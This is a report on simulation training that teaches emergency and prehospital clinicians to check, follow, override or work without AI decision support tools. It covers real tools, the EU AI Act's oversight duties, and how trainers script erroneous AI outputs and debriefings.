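# Simulation training for clinicians who use AI in emergency and prehospital care

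## AI tools in emergency care and the basics of simulation training

In simulation training, clinicians practise on invented cases, with no real patient at risk. Emergency clinicians have long used it to practise resuscitation and teamwork, and more recently to prepare for working with artificial intelligence. A nurse, doctor, paramedic or dispatcher handles a simulated case while software offers advice, which the trainers sometimes make wrong on purpose. The trainee practises checking the advice, following it when it is right, departing from it when it is wrong, and carrying on when the software stops working.

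The AI tools in this report are *decision support tools*, which give a clinician an alert, a risk estimate or a recommendation about a particular patient. An *alert* is an unrequested signal that the patient may have a condition. A *recommendation* is advice to take a specific action, such as giving a drug dose or choosing a hospital.

### From the emergency call to the emergency department

In a hypothetical case, a man finds his 74-year-old wife slumped in a chair, hard to wake, slurring her words and breathing noisily. She could have a severe infection or be having a stroke or heart attack, and an emergency call-taker could mistake her condition for cardiac arrest over the phone. AI may be used at almost every stage of her care.

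AI may be used in emergency care from the first call. A patient whose heart has stopped pumping (cardiac arrest) needs chest compressions at once, but the dispatcher has only a frightened caller's account to rely on. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation* reports that up to a quarter of cardiac arrests outside hospital go unrecognised in the first call, and Sensible Medicine's *ChatCPR* puts the time dispatchers need to recognise one at about 75 seconds. Developers used recorded calls from Copenhagen's dispatch centre to build a tool to speed up recognition. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* explains that one neural network turned the audio into text and a classifier then predicted from the text whether the call concerned an arrest. The dispatcher got the prediction without any reasons for it. *Cardiac Arrest* reports that in a randomised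 trial of machine learning alerts, recognition was 93% with the alerts and 91% without, which was not a significant difference.

Seattle's fire department uses call analysis for another purpose, as Beekman reported in *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls* (2026). Software from the Danish company Corti processes the audio of every medical call to 911, the US emergency number. Since December 2023 it has also sent dispatchers live prompts suggesting that they transfer callers with minor problems to a nurse-staffed telephone line instead of sending an ambulance right away. Dispatchers make the decision, and the department says it doesn't penalise them for ignoring a prompt. Transfers rose by 32%, though the company had announced a 50% rise. The department's medical director had also hoped that dispatchers would start using the nurse line at similar rates, but they didn't.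 A wrong transfer can harm a caller, because the city's usual ambulance response standards don't apply to the nurse line and some callers may wait hours. The department had no figures to share on whether the prompts help or harm callers. FireRescue1's *Tech officer* (2026) reported that a 2019 memo had warned of bias linked to accents, disabilities and race, and experts now want the department to suspend the tool until it completes a public evaluation.

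Other call software gives no advice. In April 2026, the Colorado Springs communications centre began testing a system that transcribes and translates 911 calls and keeps a running summary for the call taker, according to KOAA's *Colorado Springs Police Department launches AI system*. A mistranslated symptom could still mislead the call taker.

When the dispatcher decides to send an ambulance, there may be none free. In *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026) tested a tool for this situation at two Swedish dispatch centres. The tool used 2,367 variables drawn from the patient's age, sex and location, the answers to the nurse's structured questions, and the words in the nurse's free-text notes. When two or more patients were waiting, the screen marked the one at highest risk, in red if the model's confidence was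 high and in orange if it was low. The ambulance dispatcher conferred with the nurses and then chose which patient to send the ambulance to. Across 1,245 such shortages, the first ambulance went to the patient with the worst vital signs 68.3% of the time with the tool and 62.5% without it, compared with 55.7% expected from random choice. The result was of borderline statistical significance, and the trial included only low-priority patients, so the woman in the chair would probably not have qualified.

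That trial is one of only two randomised trials in *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (Lee, Kim and Chang, 2026), a review of eighteen studies. Together, the two trials showed no consistent improvement in dispatch. None of the eleven studies that developed a model tested it on independent data from elsewhere, so dispatchers may have no evidence of how well a tool performs on callers like theirs.

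The ambulance crew reaches the woman and records an electrocardiogram (ECG), a trace of the heart's electrical activity. Software can estimate from the trace whether a coronary artery is blocked. Depending on the local system, a paramedic, an emergency physician or a cardiologist then decides whether to call in the catheterisation team, who reopen blocked arteries. Most of the promising results come from running software on old traces. At one hospital the team had been called out unnecessarily 118 times in two years, and *An artificial intelligence model for electrocardiogram detection of occlusion myocardial infarction* reports that the model correctly classified 86 of those cases. *Artificial Intelligence for Cardiac Ischemia Detection* notes that gains of this kind are modelled, since no clinician saw the output while treating the patient. By contrast, *AI Applications in Electrocardiography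 for Ischemic and Structural Heart Disease* describes a model that Wang and colleagues deployed in an emergency department to read the ECGs of patients with chest pain in real time.

Her slurred speech could mean a stroke, which affects the choice of hospital because not every hospital can remove a clot from a brain artery. AI tools could help at several points. *Stroke detection in medical emergency calls* (Iversen, Ihle-Hansen and colleagues, 2026) reports an exploratory evaluation in Norway of a model that looks for signs of stroke in the call. In hospital, software can check a brain scan for a blocked artery and notify the stroke team. A German project called KIT² is developing a broader tool for tele-emergency physicians, who advise ambulance crews by data link and live video. Under the plan described in *Artificial Intelligence in Prehospital Tele-Emergency Medicine* (Durdova, Schmidt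 and colleagues, 2026), the physician enters readings such as temperature and blood pressure, along with medications and allergies, and the software suggests diagnoses, treatments and a suitable hospital. The physician remains responsible for every decision.

The crew also has to write everything down. In August 2026, Seattle began a pilot of an app that transcribes the conversation between crew and patient. According to Seattle Fire Department's *2026 Privacy Impact Assessment* (2026), the crew corrects the transcript, a large language model (software that generates text from patterns in large amounts of writing) extracts the medically relevant details, and the crew checks those details before pasting them into the patient record. Nobody can edit the emergency record after that point, so if the crew misses a wrong allergy in the second check, the hospital receives the error.

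At the emergency department, a triage nurse decides how urgently the woman needs a doctor. A triage tool uses her symptoms, vital signs and history to suggest an urgency level or estimate her risk, and the nurse may accept or change the result. Spangler and colleagues cite one such model, by Levin and colleagues (2018), which separated patients by their later outcomes better than a standard triage scale.

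While she waits, other software may monitor her vital signs, laboratory results and treatment orders for signs of deterioration or sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It alerts a nurse or doctor if it detects a problem. Glauser (2025), in *The Potential and Peril of Artificial Intelligence in the Emergency Department*, describes a sepsis model that had learned from past cases to associate antibiotics with sepsis. Because doctors prescribe antibiotics once they suspect sepsis, the alert sometimes came after a doctor had already spotted the problem.

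The last kind of tool is a language model that physicians query to look up treatments or test a diagnosis. Hashim Kareemi, an emergency physician in Vancouver, told Glauser that he consults OpenEvidence, a service that answers from peer-reviewed literature and cites its sources. He had used it for a patient who developed tissue swelling while taking a drug. The service listed alternative drugs with doses and the risk that the swelling would return. Kareemi advises opening the links and verifying the answer.

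### Uptake and attitudes

Kareemi describes the use of AI for diagnosis in emergency departments as haphazard, with each physician choosing models according to their tolerance for risk. A hospital may therefore have clinicians who rely on AI every shift but share no training in how to check it.

Two of the physicians Glauser interviewed described on-screen warnings as a nuisance. Alister Martin, who works at Massachusetts General Hospital, compared closing the pop-ups in his record system to "a sword fight". He would prefer a summary of the patient's chart, which he has about three minutes to absorb when an ambulance arrives. Kerstin de Wit, who has built a tool that flags patients at risk of a clot in the lung, says record systems have a history of warnings that people ignore. The nurses and paramedics who receive many of the alerts may see them differently.

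Durdova and colleagues surveyed 497 members of the German public in 2023 about an AI-supported tele-emergency physician, and average acceptance was 2.90 on a scale from 1 to 4. The respondents had volunteered online, and most had a university degree or a high school diploma.

### How the tool and the clinician can fail

A tool that raises alerts can make two kinds of error. A *false alarm* is an alert when the condition is absent. For example, call software might signal cardiac arrest after a husband describes a noise his wife is making, when she is snoring and has a pulse. A *missed alarm* is the absence of an alert when the condition is present, such as when a patient has sepsis but the tool raises no alert because her temperature is normal.

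Someone who notices either failure can still keep it from harming the woman. A *commission error* is a mistake a clinician makes by following wrong advice. For example, software recommends a distant stroke centre, so the crew drives past the nearest hospital and her antibiotics are delayed by forty minutes. An *omission error* is a mistake a clinician makes by failing to act because the tool gave no warning. For example, the triage nurse sees no sepsis alert, doesn't count the woman's breathing rate and sends her to the waiting room. *Automation bias*, the tendency to give a tool's output more weight than the evidence warrants, can cause either error.

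*Complacency* means checking a tool less often than its reliability justifies. For example, a physician who has agreed with the ECG software fifty times in a row might stop looking at the trace. If the software's next reading is correct, the lapse causes no harm and nobody notices it, so counting errors is a poor way to detect complacency.

*Under-reliance* is the opposite fault of rejecting or ignoring a tool's output when it is correct. For example, a dispatcher who has had five false cardiac arrest alerts in a week may dismiss a sixth that is real. In the Swedish trial, dispatchers who saw the tool's mark sent the ambulance to the marked patient 80.9% of the time. On balance, departing from the tool made their decisions worse. Spangler and colleagues calculated afterwards that if the dispatchers had always followed the mark, the sickest patient would have come first in 72.2% of shortages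 instead of 68.3%.

Dispatchers should not simply obey the tool, because by the same calculation it marked the wrong patient in more than a quarter of shortages. They lacked a way to tell the good marks from the bad ones. The colour code should have helped, since red marks were right 78.5% of the time and orange ones 67.4%, but dispatchers followed the two almost equally often, at 81.7% and 80.3%. The skill they needed is *appropriate reliance*, which means following a tool when it is right and departing from it when it is wrong. One way to depart from it is an *override*, a decision to act against a recommendation or to dismiss an alert. A clinician who can't settle the matter alone can use *escalation*, which means asking a senior or second clinician to decide or advise.

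### What simulation training consists of

The best-known piece of equipment is the manikin, a life-size model of a patient. The more elaborate ones breathe and have a pulse, and an operator can change their condition from a control desk. Manikins suit cases in which the trainee must examine and treat a patient while reading a screen. Actors are better for cases that depend on conversation, because a manikin's face and posture show little, even when an operator speaks for it through a built-in loudspeaker. A *confederate* is a member of the training team who plays a colleague, patient or relative from a script. In a case about AI, the confederate might play a senior doctor who agrees with the software when it is wrong.

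In screen-based simulation, the trainee reads or watches a case on a computer and chooses what to do. The format attracts researchers because hundreds of people can work through an identical case at little cost, but the trainee has no bleeding patient, radio calls or other demands to attend to. At the other extreme, clinicians train in their real workplace, with a crew running the case in its own ambulance or a team in its own resuscitation room. This disrupts the service, but it also reveals problems that would not show up in a training centre, such as an alert that appears on a monitor nobody can see from the bedside.

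*Fidelity* is how closely a simulation reproduces the features of real work that matter to the task. For a trainee learning to question a sepsis alert, a manikin with realistic skin adds little. The timing of the alert and the presence of other patients who also need attention probably matter much more.

A session usually has three stages. In the briefing, trainers explain the setting, the equipment and the rules. Participants then work through the case. Trainers who want to teach the use of AI normally add a *scripted tool*, a simulated AI whose outputs they have written in advance, because a real one might give correct advice when the lesson requires a mistake. The last stage is the *debriefing*, a guided discussion in which participants examine what they did and why. This discussion is particularly important when teaching the use of AI, because two trainees may accept the same correct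 recommendation when only one of them has checked the patient. All three stages are meant to achieve *transfer*, which means that participants can use a skill from training in real patient care.

### AI as the subject of training and AI as the trainer

Much of the AI in emergency training is used to run the exercise, rather than taught as a tool for trainees to use at work. Benzie County in Michigan has a five-person dispatch centre where a new dispatcher may wait a long time for a first water rescue. Police1 reports that trainers there have used a simulator called ThisGen 911, in which software plays the caller, since spring 2025. They set the caller's age, voice, accent and mood and add background noise, and the conversation changes with what the trainee asks. Afterwards the simulator produces a transcript and a score for the required questions. Trainees practise taking calls this way,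 but not deciding whether to believe an AI tool that tells them to divert one.

*Large language models in emergency medicine education* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reviews many uses of these models in training, including software that drafts cases, plays patients and prepares notes for the debriefing. This report instead covers training in which people learn to use AI on patients. A centre could combine the two by having software play the caller while a scripted tool gives the dispatcher bad advice. Fan and colleagues warn that trainees taught with language models may come to rely on the software's answers and lose practice in reasoning for themselves, so the centre would need to watch for this.

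## The skills a clinician needs, and who requires them

Trainers can't judge appropriate reliance on AI from the final decision alone, because a clinician may accept correct advice without checking it. To teach appropriate reliance, they have to break it into things a clinician does or says, then write cases that call for each one.

### Eight observable skills

The table divides the work into eight skills, roughly in the order in which a case calls for them. The examples are invented.

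| Skill | What an observer could see | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing which patients the tool was built for | A paramedic checks that the stroke software covers the patient's age group before using it | A nurse applies an adult sepsis score to a child |
| Forming one's own assessment | A triage nurse states an urgency level before opening the tool's suggestion | The nurse reads the suggestion first and then looks for findings that fit it |
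| Noticing a conflict | A dispatcher remarks that the caller describes normal breathing while the screen signals cardiac arrest | A nurse takes the absence of an alert as proof that the patient is well |
| Checking against the patient | A nurse repeats the blood pressure or asks whether the patient still takes a listed drug | The nurse rereads the alert instead of examining the patient |
| Choosing to accept, modify, reject or escalate | A physician gives the recommended drug at a lower dose because the patient's kidneys are failing | The physician follows the advice by default, or puts off the decision |
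| Telling the team | A paramedic tells her partner which hospital the tool recommended, where they are going instead and why | She overrides silently, and her partner later acts on the original advice |
| Recording the reason | A physician writes a reason that applies to this patient | He clicks the first option in the menu to close the alert |
| Continuing without the tool | A dispatcher switches to the standard questions as soon as the screen freezes | The dispatcher restarts the software while the caller waits |

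The first skill depends on information that the clinician may never have seen. The Swedish dispatch trial involved low-priority patients, so its results don't justify a dispatcher using that tool to rank a suspected cardiac arrest.

A clinician who forms an assessment before reading the tool's output can compare the two. This matters most when the tool gives no alert, because a nurse who waits for the software then has nothing to prompt her to suspect a problem. A nurse who already thinks a 74-year-old woman looks septic will notice that the alert is missing.

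Checking a tool's advice means going back to the patient or to another source that the tool didn't use. *Did EP Decide Not to Follow Recommendation of Computer Decision Aid?* (Kusterbeck, 2023) gives two examples from Dean Sittig, a professor of health informatics in Houston. Software may warn that two drugs interact even though one is a skin cream, because most alerts don't account for how a patient takes a drug. It may also warn about a drug that the patient has stopped taking. Asking the patient would reveal either mistake.

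Accepting the AI's recommendation is also an option. A trainee who rejects every recommendation will do well in any case where the advice is wrong, but is under-relying on the AI. Time pressure also changes when clinicians check the advice. A dispatcher who receives a cardiac arrest alert can't finish checking before she acts, but she can ask again about the patient's breathing while she tells the caller to kneel beside him.

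### What the competency frameworks cover

Educators have published many lists of what clinicians should know about AI. For an early one from 2023, Regina Russell and colleagues interviewed 15 experts and identified six domains, including basic knowledge of AI, its social and ethical implications, and the evaluation of tools. The domain closest to the eight skills concerns the clinical encounter, in which a clinician combines a tool's output with other information to plan a patient's care. Russell had also worked on an earlier review of the subject, *Considering Clinician Competencies for the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence–Based Tools* (2022), by Garvey, Thomas Craig and colleagues.

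*What the AI era doctor should know* (Hunt, Sprehe and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 54 publications from 22 countries on what medical students should learn, and sorted 564 statements from them into seven domains, 37 competencies and 170 learning objectives. Theory came up most often, in 46 publications. Critical appraisal of AI output appeared in 35, but only 11 contributed a statement about AI-based clinical decision support, the kind of tool most relevant to emergency staff.

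Of the 54 publications, 24 were editorials or opinion pieces, and only eight described a pilot course with evaluated outcomes. When Hunt and colleagues removed the opinion pieces, 9 of the 33 objectives on critical appraisal lost all their support, compared with 5 of the 49 on theory. The objectives closest to checking a tool therefore have weaker support than those about how AI works.

*AI Competency* (March 2026) describes a similar imbalance. Developing a competency normally takes four steps: listing it, designing training for it, choosing how to assess it and setting a pass mark. Most discussion of AI has stayed at the first step. Of the article's five domains, AI fundamentals, ethics and law, and data management are mostly knowledge, while the evaluation and use of tools are closer to practical skills. The US medical colleges' association was still compiling its own list at the time.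 *AI in the Health Sector* (2025) calls its competencies a first proposal, and *A Competency Framework for Medical AI Education* (2026) aimed to address what it described as the lack of a dedicated framework for medical professionals.

These frameworks are written for medical students or health professionals in general. An ambulance service that adopts one has to work out what its statements mean for a paramedic or a dispatcher. "Understands model performance", for instance, might become "knows that a red mark on this screen is right more often than an orange one, and gives it more weight".

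### Disagreement as a core skill

In *When Clinical AI and Learner Reasoning Conflict*, Heslin (2026), from a department of emergency medicine in New York, proposes teaching learners how to handle disagreement with an AI tool as a core skill.

In her first invented case, a medical student examines a 52-year-old woman with chest pain. The pain is sharp, changes with her position and returns when the student presses on her chest. Her ECG is normal and she has no worrying risk factors, so the student suggests sending her home to see a cardiologist later. The tool, which has processed the complaint "chest pain", rates her risk as intermediate and recommends admission for repeated troponin tests, which detect damage to the heart muscle.

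Heslin notes that this disagreement doesn't prove that either side has made an error. The tool may lack the examination findings, or it may reflect a lower tolerance for risk. The student hasn't suggested a blood test, and a normal ECG doesn't rule out a heart attack, so a supervisor might well agree more with the tool.

Heslin's method for discussing such cases has four steps, which she calls SEED:

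- *Surface*: the learner explains her reasoning, and she and the supervisor state where the tool's recommendation differs.
- *Explore*: they ask which findings weighed most with the learner, which inputs the tool uses and what it may be missing.
- *Evaluate*: they consider how confident the learner is, what would change her mind and what could happen to the patient under each plan.
- *Decide*: the learner chooses, explains the choice to the patient, arranges follow-up and says how she would document a departure from the tool.

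The steps cover the middle of the table well, from noticing a conflict to recording the reason. Heslin also describes three ways supervisors go wrong. They may defer to the tool without discussion, dismiss it outright, or never mention the disagreement, which leaves the learner unsure who is responsible for the decision.

Nobody has yet shown that SEED improves learners' decisions, and Heslin calls for studies of its feasibility and effect. It also needs a visible disagreement between the clinician and the tool. If a sepsis tool raises no alert and the nurse suspects nothing, there is no disagreement to discuss, although the patient may be in more danger than the woman with chest pain. The method has no step for when a tool stops working. Heslin suggests that short exchanges could fit into a busy shift, but a paramedic in a patient's living room often has no supervisor there to ask the questions.

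### Which emergency tools the EU AI Act covers

Some of the eight skills have a counterpart in the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The Act imposes special duties for systems it classifies as *high-risk*. It distinguishes the *provider*, which develops a system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, from the *deployer*, which uses the system under its own authority (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A hospital or ambulance service that buys a tool is normally a deployer.

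The high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act include evaluating and classifying emergency calls, dispatching emergency services or prioritising their dispatch, and triaging emergency patients. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give examples. Software that listens to a call and helps the call-taker recognise a life-threatening emergency is high-risk, and that description fits the cardiac arrest tool from Copenhagen. A system that orders patients in an emergency department without assessing them clinically is also high-risk. Software that only transcribes calls and picks out keywords is not covered by the list, nor are simulators that train first responders.

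The classification depends on what the system is for, so a provider can't avoid it just by requiring a person to approve each output. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that the guidelines aren't binding, though it expects national authorities to follow them.

The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but this year the European Union postponed them through an amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The law, which lawyers call the Digital Omnibus, came into force on 27 July, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The timeline published by FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, now gives 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A triage tool that counts as a medical device may fall under the 2028 date. FEDIL also lists a final deadline of 2 August 2030 for certain high-risk systems that public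 authorities use, which could matter to publicly run dispatch centres.

### Oversight, competence and literacy

Article 14 of the Act deals with human oversight, and the Omnibus left its wording alone. The text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to supply a high-risk system in a form that enables the people overseeing it to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

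- understand its capacities and limitations, and detect anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure.

Article 14 covers, at least in part, four of the eight skills in the table: knowing the tool's limits, noticing that something is wrong, choosing whether to follow the advice and coping with a shutdown. It does not mention forming an independent assessment, checking the patient, telling colleagues or recording a reason, so a service that trained its staff from Article 14 alone would leave out those four skills.

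*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal implications of the Act's explicit mention of automation bias. The duty concerns only awareness of the bias. A nurse can define automation bias correctly and still accept a wrong urgency level at the end of a night shift. To find out whether awareness had any effect, a trainer would have to watch her handle a case.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and to give them the support they need. That sentence is unchanged in the amended text reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*. The requirement doesn't specify a number of training hours or a test. Authority matters as much as training, because a dispatcher who has practised overriding a tool can't use that skill if her employer disciplines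 her for it.

Article 26 also requires the deployer to follow the provider's instructions for use. Under the Act, these instructions are one of the places where the provider specifies the system's context and conditions of use, so trainers can use them to teach which patients a tool suits. If the deployer has reason to think a system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend the system and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. Staff may therefore have to work without a familiar tool at short notice, which is a good reason to rehearse the last skill in the table.

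Article 4, on AI literacy, has applied since February 2025. It covers AI systems in general, so it applies to a hospital's transcription software and chatbots as well as its high-risk tools. Deployers previously had to ensure that their staff were AI-literate. The Omnibus weakened this duty because lawmakers concluded that it was too strict for some organisations and added to the burden on smaller firms. The new text, which Bundesnetzagentur's *AI literacy* quotes in full, requires deployers to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy". It explicitly exempts them from guaranteeing a specific level for any individual.

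The Bundesnetzagentur, a German federal regulator, says that Article 4 requires no standard course or certificate. An emergency department could probably comply by using a well-chosen online course. The regulator still recommends keeping records of any training, because a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of the duty of care, particularly if someone is harmed.

A European dispatch centre must already support its staff's learning, but the Act doesn't require it to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence until December 2027. None of the three articles requires simulation. A centre that runs simulated cases before the deadline would have some evidence of what its dispatchers can do, which a certificate of attendance doesn't provide.

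### Recording a departure from the tool

Article 26 requires deployers to keep the logs that a high-risk system generates for at least six months, if they control those logs. A log may show what the dispatcher saw on the screen, but it won't show why she disagreed. The law firm DLA Piper advises organisations to record and analyse overrides and to use patterns of disagreement in training, though this advice is not in the Act.

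American emergency physicians have received similar advice. David Bates, a professor of medicine at Harvard, told Kusterbeck that the safest practice is to document why a recommendation doesn't suit the patient. Sittig wants the record to show that the physician saw the recommendation and considered it before making a decision. If the decision turns out to be wrong, the record then shows an error of judgement instead of carelessness.

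A physician can't write a considered note for every alert. Sittig puts the override rate for most decision support at over 90%, and Bates acknowledges that physicians may have to override many recommendations in a single shift. Bates says a note is always reasonable in high-stakes situations, such as a possible stroke or reduced blood flow to the heart. Trainees could practise deciding when to write a note in a simulated shift with a dozen trivial drug warnings and one stroke alert, giving a reason only where a colleague would need it.

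## How to script the simulated tool, its errors and the debriefing

The script for a simulated shift sets what the software shows, when it shows it and whether it is right. A shift might include a dozen trivial drug warnings and one stroke alert, for example. Trainers start from the learning goal, which can be any of the eight observable skills. One goal might be for a nurse to repeat a blood pressure measurement before she accepts an urgency level that the software calculated from an old reading.

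### A live tool or a scripted one

Suppose the trainers choose that goal for a triage nurse, and the patient is the 74-year-old woman found slumped in her chair. They now have to decide whether to run the department's real software or write its outputs themselves.

| | Live tool | Scripted tool |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Trainers can't choose which case it gets wrong, and two trainees may get different advice about the same patient | Every trainee sees the same output at the same point, but the script has no reply to a question nobody foresaw |
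| Realism | The screen, the delays and the mistakes are real | It depends on how well the trainers copy the screen and how plausibly they write |
| Upkeep | It needs a test version separate from real patient records, and a supplier's update can change the advice overnight | Trainers must revise the outputs whenever the real tool or the treatment guideline changes |

The triage case only works if the software is wrong about this woman at this moment, so the trainers have to script its output. A live tool suits other goals, such as practising how to find the right screen quickly. Trainers can also save a real tool's outputs, including a real mistake, and replay them. This is useful with language models, which may answer the same question differently each time.

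In *Using Clinical Simulation to Evaluate AI-Enabled Decision Support*, Lyell, Lustig and colleagues (2023) used a scripted tool at Macquarie University in Australia. They asked 34 medical students to diagnose nine patients from a short history and a chest X-ray. The researchers had written two sets of findings for each X-ray, one correct and one wrong, and presented them as the work of an AI. This is called a Wizard of Oz design.

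### The patient, the answer and the outputs

The case has to contain the evidence that would expose the error. For example, the ambulance crew measured the woman's blood pressure at 14:05 and got 128/76. When she reaches the triage desk at 14:50, it has fallen to 84/50 and she is breathing 28 times a minute. The software still has the first reading, but the nurse has a cuff within reach. Lyell and colleagues recommend giving participants the information and equipment they would expect at work, so their students read the X-rays in a proper medical image viewer.

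The trainers should decide on the correct answer before anyone writes the software's advice. A panel of experienced triage nurses and emergency physicians can read the case separately and each assign an urgency level. If they disagree, the trainers can rewrite the case or keep it for discussion only. The panel should also say which other answers it would accept and how soon the nurse must act. For the X-ray study, a radiologist validated the cases and the diagnoses.

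Trainers can also base the correct answer on a real past case, because they know what the patient turned out to have. But outcomes can mislead. If a patient with an ordinary-looking headache later proves to have a brain bleed, the nurse who gave her a low priority may not have missed any sign that was visible at the time.

Each case then gets a correct and an incorrect output that differ only in the fact under test. In the correct version, the software has the 14:50 reading and suggests the highest urgency level. In the incorrect version, it has the 14:05 reading and suggests the third of five levels. Both show the time of the reading in the same small type. The layout, length, tone and stated confidence should match too, or trainees will learn to recognise a wrong output by its style.

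If half the trainees get each version, the trainers can see how much the output changed people's decisions. Lyell and colleagues also included a version with no output. Each student got three randomly assigned cases of each kind. They made the right diagnosis 81% of the time with correct findings, 60% with none and 49% with wrong ones. The 60% baseline makes it possible to measure the benefit of correct findings separately from the harm of wrong ones.

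### A catalogue of errors

A stale reading is only one kind of software error. The examples in this table are invented, and each includes a clue that a careful clinician could find.

| Error | Emergency example | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose | Someone enters a child's weight of 44 pounds as 44 kilograms, and the tool recommends more than twice the right dose of a seizure drug | The child's size, or a question to the parent |
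| Wrong patient's data | Two men with the same surname lie in neighbouring bays, and the tool recommends treating one for the other's high potassium | The date of birth on the blood result |
| Outdated readings | The triage tool rates a patient from a blood pressure taken 45 minutes earlier | The time beside the reading, or a fresh measurement |
| Patient outside the intended population | A tool built for adults who aren't pregnant gives a low risk to a woman 34 weeks pregnant with a severe headache and a blood pressure of 152/98 | The tool's instructions for use |
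| Invented fact | A language model's summary of the ambulance handover lists a blood thinner that nobody mentioned, and the stroke team holds back a clot-dissolving drug | The medication list, or a call to the daughter |
| Missing alert | A sepsis tool raises no alert for a man whose heart tablets keep his pulse slow | His breathing rate, his confusion and his mottled skin |

The simulated tool should display high confidence in the pregnant woman's case. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, a usually reliable system may not fail safely when it is used on an unfamiliar kind of patient, and may keep making confident but wrong predictions. If the script lowered the displayed confidence for her, trainees would get a hint that the real tool might not give.

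*Black Box Warning* cautions that users easily overlook facts made up by a language model. A summary with ten accurate details and one mundane error is a better test than a summary that opens with a startling claim, which anyone would question. To simulate a missing alert, the trainers leave the screen blank and put all their effort into the patient, because the only signs of trouble will come from her.

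Trainers should also vary the errors from one session to the next. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, a paper on drivers whose self-steering cars fail without warning, notes that people who meet the same few failures repeatedly may become highly practised at handling them. If the only error a department uses is an out-of-date blood pressure reading, its nurses will learn to check the time stamp but little about spotting other errors.

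### How hard the error should be to find

An obvious error is a poor test of whether clinicians check the software's advice. If the software recommends ten times the usual dose of morphine, almost everyone will refuse to give it, including physicians who never check for subtler errors.

An ambiguous error is hard to score fairly. Heslin's chest pain case, in which a supervisor could have defended either plan, is good for discussion, but a score on it would only measure agreement with whoever wrote the answer key. A trainee could unfairly fail for making a reasonable decision.

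A scripted error is useful if a clinician will find it by looking properly and miss it otherwise. A misread heart tracing can work this way because the tracing appears beside the software's interpretation. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted the software's mistaken diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases. In 10% of cases, the mistake led to unnecessary treatment with rhythm drugs and blood thinners.

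The difficulty of the case without the software also matters. The Macquarie students got four in ten diagnoses wrong when they had no software. Group averages can still be compared at that error rate, but individual scores are unreliable, because when a student gave a wrong diagnosis after wrong advice, nobody could tell whether the advice had caused it.

### How often the tool should be wrong

Suppose the real tool is wrong in 5% of cases and its errors are independent. About 26% of six-case sessions would then contain any error (1 − 0.95⁶). Trainers would need sixty cases to expect three errors, which would take ten hours at ten minutes a case, and about four in ten of those runs would still contain fewer than three.

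A less accurate tool is more likely to make an error during a training session. At the Swedish dispatch tool's error rate of about 28%, roughly 86% of six-case sessions would contain at least one error. But a trainer using the tool live couldn't choose which error the dispatcher saw.

Trainers therefore add errors. Errors in two of six cases make a rate of 33%, nearly seven times the 5% that staff would meet at work, and trainees may notice. Trainees who expect the next output to be wrong will check it more carefully than they would on an ordinary shift, so the session will overstate how well they catch errors at work. They may also start rejecting good advice.

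People can miss far more targets when targets are rare. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory task in which people looked for a target on a screen. They missed 7% of targets when half the trials contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when one in a hundred did. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, found the same pattern in a working hospital. Over nine months, they slipped 50 X-rays with breast cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of a screening service. The service missed a much higher percentage of the cancers than six radiologists did when they later read all 100 X-rays in a session where cancer was common.

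The extra vigilance can also cause more false alarms. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to help people find rare targets. The only one that worked was to mix in bursts of trials where targets were common and people got feedback on their answers, but it also made them report more targets that weren't there.

A clinician checking software has a different job from a radiologist searching an image, but the frequency of failures also mattered in a spacecraft simulator. In *Level of Automation and Failure Frequency Effects on Simulated Lunar Lander Performance*, Marquez and Ramirez had ten pilots fly 32 landings each. Pilots who met a failure in 75% of landings diagnosed failures better than those who met one in 25% of landings. The study had only five pilots in each group, and the thrusters or radar failed while the automation stayed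 reliable.

Whatever error rate they choose, trainers do better to fix the number of errors than to leave it to chance. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* describes a ship-identification task in which the researchers set the software to be 90% accurate for one group over the first five rounds. The software identified all eight ships correctly in one round and seven of eight in each of the other four, so every participant in that group saw exactly four errors in forty decisions.

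### The first failure after a long run of correct outputs

At work, the tool's most important error may be its first after weeks of good advice. According to NASA's lecture slides on automation, people respond particularly badly to a first failure because it is "totally unexpected".

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, tested this in Berlin with engineering students who ran a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. The students had to identify faults and order the right repairs. In the first experiment, 42 students had an aid that named the fault and 14 worked without one. The aid was right 18 times in a row and then wrong, and 18 of the 42 students followed the wrong diagnosis. Without the aid, 13 of the 14 students identified the same fault correctly, so the fault itself wasn't hard.

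Eleven of the 18 students had opened every reading they needed to see that the aid was wrong. Those who followed the aid had spent no longer on each reading than when it was right, while those who caught the error slowed down and studied the numbers. Manzey and colleagues call this looking but not seeing. A trainer who only checks whether the nurse repeats the blood pressure would miss it.

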